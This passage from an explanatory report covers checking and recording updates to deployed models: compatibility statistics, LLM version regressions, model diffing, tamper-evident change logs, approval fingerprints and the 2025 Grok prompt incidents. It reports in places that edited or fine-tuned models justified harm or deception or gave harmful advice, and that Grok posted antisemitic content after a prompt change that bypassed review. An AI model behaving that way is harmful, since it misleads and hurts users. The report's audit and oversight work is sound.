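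Bansal and colleagues tested ordinary retraining on three high-stakes classification tasks and found that it did not produce compatible updates. They propose adding a penalty for new errors, so that training minimises

ordinary error + λ × error on cases that the old version got right

A larger λ preserves more of the old version's correct answers, but may make the new version less accurate overall. Only organisations that retrain their own models can use this method. Others can still calculate the score and refuse an update that gets too many previously correct answers wrong.

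The same count works for other parts of a deployed system. In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) applied it to the search program that finds documents for a language model. They replaced BM25, an older method based on matching words, with newer methods based on neural networks. On 648 financial questions, BM25 found a relevant passage among its top ten results for 306, and one of the replacements did so for 462. That replacement succeeded on 184 questions where BM25 had failed, but failed on 28 where BM25 had succeeded, for a compatibility of 90.8%. If a hospital upgraded its assistant's search this way, nurses would get better sources overall but would lose some they had come to rely on.

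The result also depends on what counts as right. On a set of questions that need several passages, the replacements lost about 2% of BM25's successes when Irankhah and Arif counted finding any relevant passage as a success, but between 12% and 17% when they required every relevant passage. The problem is more serious for the asthma edit, because restoring care to asthmatics lowers the compatibility score if "right" means agreement with the old outcomes. The reviewer therefore has to define "right" before looking at the score.

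A single compatibility score can also conceal who bears the damage. The 60 repaired and 40 broken cases might divide like this:

| Patients | Cases | Right before | Right after | Repaired | Broken | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 800 | 730 | 770 | 55 | 15 | 97.9% |
| 80 and over | 200 | 170 | 150 | 5 | 25 | 85.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 920 | 60 | 40 | 95.6% |

The new version is better overall but clearly worse for the oldest patients. The compatibility score also gives the same weight to two different errors, a needless admission and a missed death.

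### Whether the difference could be chance

The new version corrected 60 of the old version's errors and introduced 40 new ones, but another sample of 1,000 patients might have produced the opposite result. Since both versions scored the same patients, the test should compare them case by case. *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), which compares models that match patients to the right kind of doctor, warns that separate confidence intervals for two models don't account for how often the models agree on individual cases. The intervals can therefore overlap even when one model clearly beats the other on the cases where they differ.

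McNemar's exact test uses only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, sets out the reasoning. If the versions were equally good, each of these cases would be equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The question is then how often 100 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, in either direction:

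p = 2 × [C(100, 60) + C(100, 61) + ... + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.057

Here C(100, 60) is the number of ways to choose 60 cases out of 100. Two equally good versions would give a split at least this uneven about 5.7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The hospital therefore has some, but not strong, evidence that the new version is better.

If the new version had repaired 30 cases and broken 10, the net gain would still have been 20 cases, but p would be about 0.002. A given gain is more convincing when fewer cases change. Among the oldest patients in the table above, the new version repaired 5 cases and broke 25, which gives a p of about 0.0003, so chance is a poor explanation for the harm to them.

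Someone who tests many subgroups will find some differences by luck. With ten independent tests and no real differences, there is about a 40% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05. Holm's method corrects for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The Bangla study tested four pairs of models, and the p-value for one apparent difference rose from 0.035 to 0.104 after this correction.

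Such corrections prevent false alarms, but they also make real harm harder to detect. A reviewer who sees a worrying result in one subgroup should collect more cases from that group before dismissing it.

A test on a small group can miss a substantial rate of harm. The edit to the pneumonia model's age curve affected only 28 patients in the sample. Suppose the hospital tests such an edit on 28 new patients aged over 100 and finds no harm. A common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate of harm at 3 divided by the number of cases, here 3/28, or about 11% (the exact calculation gives 10%). If the edit really harmed 11% of these patients, a test on 28 of them would still find no harm about 4% of the time. To rule out a rate above 1%, the hospital would need to test about 300 such patients and find no harm, and it may not see that many in decades. In that case, the hospital should state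 this limit in its justification and rely on medical reasoning and close monitoring after release.

### When users give the data back to the model

Users' knowledge is valuable because it adds to the training data. But a user who has studied the model's charts may repeat what the charts show, and the system may count this as independent confirmation. The result is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data that do not hold for new cases. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) examined this problem in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*.

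One system predicted star ratings from reviews of kitchen products. It had only 500 reviews to learn from and 824 words and phrases to consider, so it also used people's judgements of which ones were relevant. It estimated a 70% chance that "buy this" was relevant. Suppose a user sees this figure and answers 77%. A naive system treats the two figures as separate evidence and multiplies the odds. A chance of 70% is odds of 2.33 to 1, and 77% is 3.35 to 1, so the product is 7.8 to 1, or 89%. The system ends up more confident than the user, even though the user's answer already took its estimate into account.

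The proposed remedy is to work out what the user added:

user's own evidence = odds the user reports / odds the system showed

Here the ratio is 3.35/2.33, or about 1.4. Multiplying the system's original odds by this ratio gives the correct estimate of 77%. If the user repeats 70%, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays the same, whereas the naive system would have raised it to 84%.

Daee and colleagues tried this with 48 students and researchers, and excluded three who had skipped most questions or rushed. Each participant judged up to 70 words with sliders. The sliders started at zero for 23 participants and at the system's estimates for the other 22. The second group's answers correlated more strongly with the system's estimates, averaging 0.46 against 0.33 for the first group.

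The researchers then measured the error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars) on 4,649 other reviews. It was 1.835 without feedback, 1.744 with naive use of the second group's feedback, and 1.705 with the correction. The correction helped for all 22 participants. Because of double counting, naive use reduced the error by nearly a third less than the corrected version did.

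The remedy assumes that people combine what they know with what they see as probability theory prescribes, and Daee and colleagues concede that people often do not. The experiment also had only one round of feedback, whereas a doctor who retrains a model ten times while watching the score has many more opportunities to reinforce a coincidence in the data.

The same mistake can occur when a person edits a curve by hand. A doctor sees that predicted risk jumps at 65, thinks of a plausible explanation and approves the jump. The reviewer may then treat the data and the doctor's approval as two independent reasons, even though the doctor came up with the explanation after seeing the curve. As a simple precaution, the doctor can sketch the expected curve before seeing the model's. The hospital should also keep the final test cases away from everyone who works on the change.

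### Comparing two versions of a language model

A provider may replace the model behind an assistant while the hospital's own instructions stay the same. New versions usually score higher on average, but they still get some questions wrong that the old version got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example in which the older model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal and the newer one chose the howler monkey.

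Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign to identify such cases while the model runs. They studied six updates of open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The new model's low confidence was the best sign for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models gave to the same text helped more often.

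They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. In the three cases they discuss, using the better sign caught between 29% and 40% of the broken answers, but only one case showed a clear net gain, because the old version got some questions wrong that the new one had answered correctly. An organisation that wants to know what an update breaks still has to test it before release.

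A test before release should ask each question several times. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked successive versions of two open models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, but the new version did reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It improved in economics, law and psychology and got worse in physics. The newer of the two Qwen models improved in physics and got worse in law. A law office would therefore have had reason to worry about the Qwen update, and a physics department about the Llama update.

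For the Llama pair, Cacioli also found that comparing a single run of each version would have missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and that a quarter of the changes it did find were within the range of noise. However, Cacioli's standard for a reliable change is lenient for questions of middling difficulty. If both versions answer a question correctly half the time, their scores will differ by two or more out of ten by chance about half the time, and for the Llama models a difference of two was enough to count as reliable. The median change was five out of ten, though, so the main finding probably holds.

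All these tests use questions that somebody thought to ask. A newer group of methods, known as model diffing, looks for differences that nobody predicted. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe one that needs only the two versions' answers:

1. Give both versions the same 1,000 real user messages.
2. Have another language model list the differences between each pair of answers.
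3. Group similar differences and summarise each group in a sentence, such as "the new version uses more tables".
4. Check each sentence on 500 new messages.

The method found changes that Google had not documented between two versions of its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. For instance, the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. This might matter to a hospital whose assistant's answers appear on a small screen that cannot display tables.

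The method also found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, even though it did so in only 3.4% of cases. But it missed that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman, because that model's answers to those messages almost never showed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues' framework evaluates the differences a method reports and cannot measure how many the method missed.

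Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, add a stricter check. One language model reads pairs of answers from the versions before and after the change and proposes a difference between them. A second model receives the proposed difference and new answers, but not which version wrote them, and scores how well each answer fits either version. The method keeps a proposed difference only if it separates the versions better than chance, after correcting for the number of proposals tested. Each proposal costs about nine US cents.

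After researchers edited ten facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, some of them about places such as Tirana, the capital of Albania, the model kept bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. It also described entertainers as political figures and was more likely to justify harm or deception. A standard test that looked only at "yes" or "no" answers had shown almost no change. A hospital that asks a provider to edit one fact about asthma should therefore also test the model on subjects unrelated to asthma.

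The method's findings depend on the questions asked. Pope and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Questions about values and personality revealed no differences, but on prompts about people and other named subjects, the model more often left blanks or got facts wrong. Even when a difference is confirmed, parts of its description may be wrong, because confirmation shows only that the description helps to tell the versions apart. The method may also miss rare failures.

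Other tools need more access to the model. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) finds narrow contexts in which one model predicts text better than another, such as the word "were" in "if you were". A research project at Anthropic compares the internal components of models with different designs, but a single comparison can produce thousands of components. Neither method is practical for a benefits office that rents its assistant.

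Two simpler tests could work well for the office. It could first compare the old and new versions' answers to past questions, without deciding in advance what to look for. This might suggest, for example, that the new version gives longer answers and mentions appeals less often. Caseworkers could then rerun their 200 test questions, adding some about appeals, to see whether the new version leaves claimants worse off.

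### When experts disagree about an edit

Two competent people can look at the same evidence and make different edits. Wang and colleagues observed this when they tested GAM Changer, their program for editing additive models, with seven data scientists. All seven had built such models at work, four of them in finance. Each spent about an hour with a model that predicted whether people would repay a loan.

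One of its curves showed how an applicant's debt-to-income ratio affected the score for repayment. The score rose as the ratio went from 0% to 3%, stayed level until 8%, and then fell. The rise seems odd because it makes people with almost no debt look riskier than people with a little. Five participants thought it made sense, since applicants without debt may have little experience of repaying loans. The researchers had suggested raising the score at the low end as an exercise, but told participants to edit as they saw fit.

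| Participant | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Kept the rise, but smoothed small bumps | The bumps were probably accidents of the data |
| P3 | Raised the low end to the level part | Other variables, such as the number of open accounts, already cover inexperience |
| P4 | Was uncomfortable with raising it | Would first ask experts in finance |
| P7 | Raised the low end to the level part | "We do not want a model to punish people with no debt" |

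Participants also disagreed about editing models in general. P2 thought retraining a model until it learned the expected pattern was more objective than editing it. P3 worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Two others found editing natural because they already revised models with experts in their field.

Seven volunteers from one software community cannot show how common such disagreements are, and none of them was affected by the result. But P3 and P7 produced the same curve for different reasons, so different evidence would count against each edit. A justification therefore has to include the reason for an edit.

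P3's factual claim is open to doubt. In an additive model, the curve for debt represents what remains after the other curves' contributions. If the model already uses the number of open accounts, that number probably does not explain the low score for people without debt. An analyst can check this by comparing predicted and actual repayment for applicants with little debt and few accounts, before and after the edit. If the edited model overestimates their repayment, P3's reason for the edit does not hold.

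The same result would not refute P7, who might accept less accurate predictions to treat these applicants better. An analyst can still work out how many extra defaults that would involve. Suppose the bank approves 50 more applicants because of the edit and 8 of them default, compared with 5 in 50 among its other customers. The bank would then be accepting 3 more defaults per 50 loans than it does with those customers, and someone has to decide whether that is reasonable.

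### When a value judgement may override the data

Many apparent conflicts between values and data are disagreements about facts. The doctors who removed the asthma effect did so because they knew why the records were misleading, not because they put compassion above the evidence. Anyone who claims that records are misleading should likewise be able to explain why, and not just appeal to experience. If a loan officer insists that people who change jobs often are unreliable, but the records show that they repay, the records should prevail unless the officer can say what is wrong with them.

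The edit for patients over 100 involved a value judgement, because nobody knew whether their low scores were right. Preferring needless admissions to missed ones is reasonable under uncertainty, but that preference should no longer apply if better evidence becomes available. The justification could include a description of that evidence, such as a study of very old patients at several hospitals.

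P7's position differs from the others because more data might never change it. Such a judgement can still justify an edit if it is lawful and its author presents it as a judgement, states the edit's drawbacks, and shows who bears them. A bank may decide to be generous to people without debt, but it may not cite "our values" to justify treating an ethnic group worse.

As with a new threshold, the decision belongs to whoever is accountable for both sides of the trade-off. In the hospital, that is the clinical safety committee. In a bank, it is the manager who sets lending policy, with legal advice. At a benefits office, priority may already be set by law, in which case neither caseworkers nor a vendor may use a model to change it. The people affected should also have a say, since they may see harms that the staff do not. Wang and colleagues plan to work with experts and people whom edited models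 would affect to develop guidelines for editing. They acknowledge that their program's safeguards cannot stop a user from deliberately building in bias or manipulating predictions.

For contested changes, an organisation can bring in an outside assessor. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review of both a system's results and the process behind them. The assessor interviews everyone from managers to affected communities, compares the organisation's practice with a written standard, and recommends improvements. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues tried the review on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts about it. The early results were positive, but the study did not test whether a better process leads to better outcomes. An assessor could establish whether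 the bank's estimate of 3 extra defaults is sound and whether the right manager approved it, but the bank would still have to decide whether to accept the extra defaults.

If the decision-makers cannot agree, they still have to decide what to use in the meantime. The obvious choice, keeping the old version, leaves the suspected fault in place, so it is not neutral. The hospital should choose the interim arrangement that would do the least damage if it turned out to be wrong. For asthmatics, that is the temporary rule that sends them all to a specialist.

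## Recording changes so that they can be traced

In an invented case, the hospital releases version 4 of the pneumonia model on 2 March. On 9 March, a man with asthma comes to the emergency department with pneumonia. He scores 9.1%, below the 10% threshold for admission, so the doctor sends him home. He dies two days later, and his family asks whether the model was to blame.

An investigator has to begin with what the doctor saw and which version of the model produced it. The hospital stores a version number with every score, and this patient's score came from version 3. The update to version 4 had failed on the emergency department's server, and nobody had noticed. Version 4 no longer treats asthma as protective and would have given him a score of 11.1%.

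The investigator then needs to know how the two versions differ, who wrote, reviewed and approved the change, what reason they gave and what their tests showed. The hospital also has to find everyone else version 3 scored after 2 March. If the records include version numbers, a search might find eleven patients, including another asthmatic still at home whom the hospital can call back.

People have to record most of the information about a change when they make it. A program can compare two old files years later, but it can't recover the reason for the change if nobody wrote it down.

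### A complete entry

The hospital's entry for version 4 might look like this:

| Field | Entry 31 |
|---|---|
| System and use | Pneumonia risk score, used to decide whom to admit |
| Versions | Model 3 becomes model 4. Unchanged: data pipeline 12, threshold 10%, alert text 5 |
| Exact difference | The score for "asthma: yes" changes from −0.20 to +0.02, the same as for "asthma: no". No other value changes |
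| Author | Dr Marsh proposed the change; T. Adeyemi, analyst, edited the file |
| Reviewer | P. Nair, analyst, who had no part in the proposal |
| Approver | Dr Lindqvist for the clinical safety committee, with the bed manager, 24 February |
| Reason | Version 3 scores asthmatics too low because earlier asthmatics received intensive care. Full justification attached |
| Tests | Of 190 asthmatics, 29 moved above 10%; 790 other patients kept their scores. We rejected a draft that set the asthma score to 0, because it left asthmatics slightly below otherwise identical patients |
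| Approved file | Fingerprint 7c1e90… |
| Release | 2 March, 06:10, all departments, by J. Cole, IT |
| Decisions affected | Every score in the decision log marked "model 4", from number 8,214 |
| Condition for reversal | A changed score for anyone without asthma, or more than 15 extra admissions in three months |
| Previous entry | Fingerprint 4fa2b8… |

The entry also lists the parts that did not change, such as the threshold, because the score alone does not explain why the patient went home. A program should compare the two files to record the exact difference, since an author may describe only the change they intended. The EU AI Act will require logs, but they need not include reasons, so the hospital has to add that field itself.

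Each entry should name a person as the author of the change. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that software accounts outnumber human accounts in companies by more than 80 to 1. If an entry names only an account called "model-updater", the investigator still has to find out who started the software.

The release field in entry 31 turns out to be wrong. The hospital should correct it in a new entry: "Entry 31 is wrong about the emergency department, which ran model 3 until 11 March." It should also keep the old entry, because the investigator may need to know what the staff believed on 9 March.

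A separate decision log has one line for each score, with the time, the facts the model received, the version of each component, the result on the screen and what the doctor did. For a language-model assistant, the line should include the provider's name for the model version, the instructions the hospital can see, the retrieved documents and the full answer, because the hospital may be unable to recreate the answer later.

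### Why a record of the model is not enough

With only the files for version 3, the investigator would find a negative score for asthma and a model that fitted its training data well. The fault lay in using that model to decide on admissions. Only the papers from when the hospital acquired the model could show who chose to use it this way and whether anyone questioned the choice.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) therefore argues that organisations should keep records of the whole decision process. It calls a process reviewable if its records let others assess both single decisions and the process as a whole. The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. A court generally asks whether the decision-maker followed a proper process, for example by considering all the relevant information and nothing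 irrelevant, rather than whether the outcome was right. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but courts can still examine the steps that led to a decision.

The framework has four stages:

- Commissioning: defining the problem, assessing the likely impact, and buying the system or its parts.
- Model building: collecting and preparing data, then training and testing the model.
- Decision-making: putting the system into use, making decisions with it, and following their consequences.
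- Investigation: auditing the process and disclosing records to outsiders.

For each stage, an organisation works out who may have to account to whom, and what the people receiving the account would need to know. A regulator might want the test results for every subgroup, while the dead man's family needs to know which score he got and why the wrong version was running.

Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from written procedure. The investigator, for instance, would have wrongly concluded from the hospital's release procedure that every department had version 4. They also warn that incomplete records can lead reviewers to the wrong cause. Some gaps are deliberate, as when a supplier claims trade secrecy, but others arise because nobody thinks to record organisational matters. Recording everything, however, gives reviewers too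 much to sift through. A good record is relevant to the people who will use it, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible.

Cobbe and colleagues offer a framework for deciding what to record, but they did not test it in an organisation, and they leave the choice of records for each kind of system to further research. It helps the hospital mainly by extending the search for missing records to the years before the first score.

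### Edit histories

Programmers have long used version control, which saves a snapshot of a project after each change. GAM Changer, which a team used to edit the pneumonia model, does the same for a model's curves. As Wang and colleagues describe, before accepting an edit, the user sees how many training cases fall in the selected part of the curve. Accepting the edit creates a "commit", a snapshot with a time, an identifier and a message. The program drafts the message, and the user can add the reason for the edit.

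Users can open and compare earlier versions. Before saving the finished model, the program requires users to review and confirm all the edits. It then saves the history with the model. Wang and colleagues intend this to catch mistakes and encourage accountability.

The commit history works well for an editor's own notes, but the hospital needs more for an official record. The automatic commit message describes what changed but not why. The listed contents of a commit do not include the name of the editor or an approver. Users can also delete edits from the history, which is convenient while they are experimenting but would let someone remove an embarrassing attempt before release.

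### Making later alterations visible

An official log should be append-only, meaning people can add entries but not change or remove old ones. Access rights can enforce this for most staff, though an administrator can often bypass them. A hash chain makes such tampering visible.

A hash function turns a text or file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and almost any change gives a different one. In a hash chain, a program calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

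In a toy version, each entry contains only the admission threshold. Its fingerprint is the last three digits of (37 × previous fingerprint) + threshold, and the first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Threshold | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 37 × 0 + 10 = 10 | 010 |
| 2 | 15% | 37 × 10 + 15 = 385 | 385 |
| 3 | 10% | 37 × 385 + 10 = 14,255 | 255 |

During a busy week, a ward manager raised the threshold to 15%, and later put it back to 10%. Suppose someone tries to hide this by changing the second entry to 10%. The fingerprint for that entry should now be 380, which does not match the 385 in the log. If the forger also changes the 385 to 380, the third calculation becomes 37 × 380 + 10 = 14,070, and the last fingerprint changes from 255 to 070.

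A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint from the altered entry onward, and the new chain will look valid. The chain protects the log only if somebody else holds a copy of a recent fingerprint. If the hospital had sent the fingerprint 255 to the model's provider, the provider could show that the log had changed. Entries made after the hospital last sent a copy are unprotected, so the hospital should send one often, perhaps every night.

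The toy function has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so a forger would soon find a false entry with the same fingerprint as the original. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and no one knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.

Logs can also change without anyone falsifying them. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public log of suggested edits and the decisions on them. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, compared this log with a copy that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism had made months earlier. Many edits that the copy listed as accepted now appeared as rejected. In the article on the actress Prunella Scales, this had happened to nine of ten early edits, although the article still seemed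 to contain them. A mass rewrite of the encyclopedia probably broke the links between the edits and the passages they referred to, causing the software to relabel the edits.

DiResta and Robertson discovered this only because an outsider had copied the log. A fingerprint would have shown that the log had changed, but they needed a full copy to find out what it used to contain.

### Tying an approval to one exact change

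Even an accurate log may show that people approved one thing and released another. In *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that prevents this for database queries. A user asks for a dashboard in plain language, the agent writes the query, and the user must approve it before it runs on real company data. The program ties the approval to a SHA-256 fingerprint of the tool's name and the exact query. If the agent then changes even the date range, the fingerprint no longer matches and the user must approve the new query. Each approval works once, even if the query fails.

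In one test on real data, the agent's first query contained an invalid table name. The agent corrected the query, but had to get a new approval before running it. Wu and colleagues also staged ten faults, including altered queries, repeated calls and failures to save the agent's state. Each time, the program responded as they had specified, and no unapproved query ran.

This is good evidence that the mechanism works as its developers designed it to, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that an attacker could not get round it. They also did not study whether users read the queries they approve. The log can have gaps too. The program stops if the approval check fails, but if it cannot write to the audit log, it notes the error and carries on, because they did not want a failed log entry to block a harmless query. For releasing a new model, the hospital should choose the opposite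 rule and stop the release if it cannot be logged, since a release can usually wait an hour, but switching the model off should still work when the log fails.

The hospital can tie each approval to a specific model file in the same way. The committee approves the fingerprint of the file that the analyst tested, and the servers run only a file with that fingerprint. With this check, the emergency department's server would have raised an alarm on the morning of 2 March.

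A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. The approver's software combines the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. If providers sign their models, a hospital can detect a file that someone altered in transit. The signature does not make the model safe, and it covers the threshold and the instructions only if the signed package includes them.

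### Recording requests and results

The change someone requests may differ from the change the system makes. *Interactive Training 2* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for changing a model's settings while it trains. People, scripts and AI agents send requests to the same queue, and the training program carries them out at points where a change is safe. If a requested value is outside the permitted range, the program replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The journal of changes therefore has to contain both the request, with its source and time, and the result.

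In one example, an AI agent asks at 6:01:46 for a saved copy of the model. The journal records that the request succeeded. Two seconds later, it records that the copy exists, along with the training step and the model's error at that point. The journal also keeps records of training rounds that went badly. In one such round, the agent chose a poor mix of training texts and the score fell. The notes on that failure led to a better mix in the next round.

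Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the journal in five training projects, in which an AI agent was in charge of the changes. They did not ask an outsider to use the journal to investigate a fault. They add that high-stakes use would still need approval gates, rules for rollback and safety checks for each task.

*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj et al., 2026) describes a system that records AI applications in live use. Its example is an assistant that recommends whether to approve loans. Traccia stores the model's name, fingerprints of the input and output, any safety warnings, and the reviewer's identity, decision and comments. It can export the records as one file with its own fingerprint, and label each record with the relevant article of the EU AI Act.

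The paper explains Traccia's design and compares its features with those of eight other products, but it reports no measurements of how reliably Traccia captures events. It calls the resulting documentation tamper-proof, which is too strong if the fingerprint is only in the exported file, because anyone who alters the file can calculate a new fingerprint. Traccia mostly observes and raises alerts, and Naik and colleagues leave policies that can block an agent to future work.

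Traccia keeps reviews and incident reports in a separate database, but deletes the raw traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan. An investigator looking into a loan refused two years earlier might therefore find that the bank can prove a reviewer approved the refusal, but can no longer show what the assistant did.

### The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered questions about subjects such as business software with replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim with little evidence behind it. In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for the Grok bot on the social network X. The change, made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI admitted that someone had bypassed its review process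 for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) also reports this.

This account is much less complete than the hospital's sample entry. It gives the time of the change and a vague description, but not the exact wording, who made the change, why, or how they got around the review. The incident was also the second of its kind that year. According to The Decoder, xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for an unauthorised change in February. A rule that requires review is clearly weaker than software that refuses to run an unapproved prompt, although nobody outside xAI can tell whether such software would have stopped this change.

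xAI promised extra checks, a monitoring team on duty around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Publication soon proved useful. In early July, the company told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid well-supported claims that are "politically incorrect". Fortune (2025) could report how this differed from the version of two months earlier.

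On 8 July, Grok began to post antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. The programmer Simon Willison guessed that the newly published lines were responsible. xAI then blamed a code update that had been live for 16 hours. It had found the harmful instructions by experiment. One was "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out that this sentence was not in the history of the published prompts. The public record had drawn attention to the wrong lines, which is the danger that Cobbe and colleagues describe. Willison noted that xAI updated the published prompts by hand, and he recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

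Even a complete set of prompts might not have explained the messages. Willison quotes another developer, Ian Bicking, who argued that a small prompt change would not make other companies' models behave this way. If so, part of the cause was how xAI had trained the model, which a prompt history would not record.

Publishing Grok's instructions worked better as a way to trace changes a week later. Grok had been searching for Musk's opinions before answering some questions, and xAI published a new instruction that its responses "must stem from your independent analysis". Willison could link to the exact edit and to a later addition to another new instruction.

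xAI seems to have since stopped publishing its prompts. Its GitHub page dates the last update of the prompts to 18 November 2025, but lists updates to other projects as late as 10 September 2026. The company more likely changed its prompts without publishing the changes than left them alone for ten months. In the spring of 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI company that publishes the prompts of its chat products. Anthropic's record also has gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that the published prompts do not apply to developers who use the models through Anthropic's programming interface, and that they leave out the descriptions of some tools.

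The British MP Jess Asato is also using Grok's prompt as evidence in her lawsuit against xAI over sexualised images that Grok made of her. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports her lawyers' allegation that the prompt put no restrictions on adult sexual content and told the model to "assume good intent". A summary by the news aggregator AInauten describes the instructions in her claim as publicly posted. If so, publication gave Asato evidence that she would otherwise have had to ask a court to obtain.

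### What a log cannot prove

A log cannot prove that the stated reason for a change was the real one. The ward manager who raised the threshold to 15% may have written "too many needless admissions" when the real motive was a shortage of beds. An investigator can check whether the ward was full that week and whether anyone had counted needless admissions before the change. The answers may make the stated reason more or less believable.

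A signature also cannot prove that the reviewer understood the change. The times in a log can show haste, as with the loan reviewer who approved three hundred account freezes a day, but a reviewer who kept the file open for an hour may not have been reading it. The hospital could ask reviewers to write down, before they see the test results, which patients the change will affect and by how much. A reviewer who predicts that version 4 will raise only asthmatics' scores has at least understood what the edit does.

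A log cannot show whether it is complete. A hash chain protects existing entries, but it has no gap if someone changes the threshold without recording it. To detect such a change, the hospital has to compare the log with something outside it. Every night, a program could calculate the fingerprints of the files and settings in use and compare them with the latest approved ones. The hospital usually cannot inspect the files of an assistant it rents, so it has to rely on rerunning its test questions, as the benefits office does.

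### Privacy and the surveillance of staff

The investigator can't check the dead man's score without the 46 facts the model received about him. Storing these for every patient creates another collection of medical data that someone could steal or misuse. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records may also interest the police and surveillance agencies, and that the danger is greatest for people who are already vulnerable. A benefits office that keeps every conversation with its assistant, for example, will have accounts of evictions, illnesses and debts.

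Removing personal details helps only up to a point. Traccia can replace email addresses before it stores a conversation, and a loan score should not depend on them. But if the hospital removed patients' ages, nobody could recalculate their scores. The hospital would do better to keep the facts used in the scores, restrict who can see them and delete them after a fixed period.

Removing a patient's data from an old entry in a hash chain breaks every later link. The hospital can avoid this by keeping the data in an ordinary database and putting only a fingerprint of it in the chain. It should add a long random number to each patient's data before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the data. Otherwise, someone could try out plausible patient records until one matched the fingerprint.

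Staff have less reason to object to a log of changes than to a log of everyday use. A change log records the few people who deliberately altered a tool that others rely on, and they should expect to answer for it. A log of everyday use can show how long each doctor looked at each score and how often they disregarded it. If managers use these figures to rank doctors, some will follow scores they doubt, and the hospital will lose disagreements that might have revealed a fault in the tool.

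The hospital still needs the doctor's name when a patient dies, but it can give managers only the totals for each ward and require a written reason before anyone looks up an individual doctor. Cobbe and colleagues recommend recording who opens audit data, when and why, so the hospital should log these searches. Staff representatives could then check whether managers look up doctors only to investigate harm or also before performance reviews.

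## Telling users that a model has changed, and undoing the change

Version 4 of the pneumonia model gives asthmatics higher scores than version 3 did. A doctor who had noticed that version 3 scored them too low might have got into the habit of adding two percentage points. If nobody tells this doctor about version 4, they will still treat an asthmatic's score of 8.5% as 10.5%, correcting for a fault that the update has already corrected.

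### Update opacity

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for the underlying problem, in which expert users cannot tell why the current version of a model gives a different output for the same case than an earlier version did. Ordinary explanation methods are little help because they explain only the version in use. For example, a chart of the reasons for a patient's score of 11.1% today does not show why the same patient would have scored 9.1% last month.

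The problem is worst for people who know the old version well, since they have learned when to rely on it. In this made-up example, doctors follow the model for younger patients and check every score for older ones:

| Patients | Number | What doctors do | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | 700 | Follow the score | 20 | 70 |
| 80 and over | 300 | Check the score | 80 | 10 |
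| All | 1,000 | | 100 | 80 |

The update raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. But if doctors catch every error they check for, the number of errors that affect patients rises from 20 to 70. That number falls to 10 once the doctors learn to check the younger patients instead, though this more than doubles the number of scores they have to check. Hatherley cites evidence that people and models perform worse together after an update and recover as the people adapt, and argues that update opacity slows the recovery.

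*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) counts an update as compatible with a user's habits only if the new version is right in every case where the user trusts the model and the old version was right. Unlike the compatibility score described earlier, this test does not count new errors that users would catch anyway. The update in the table fails the test because at least 50 of the 70 errors among younger patients are new.

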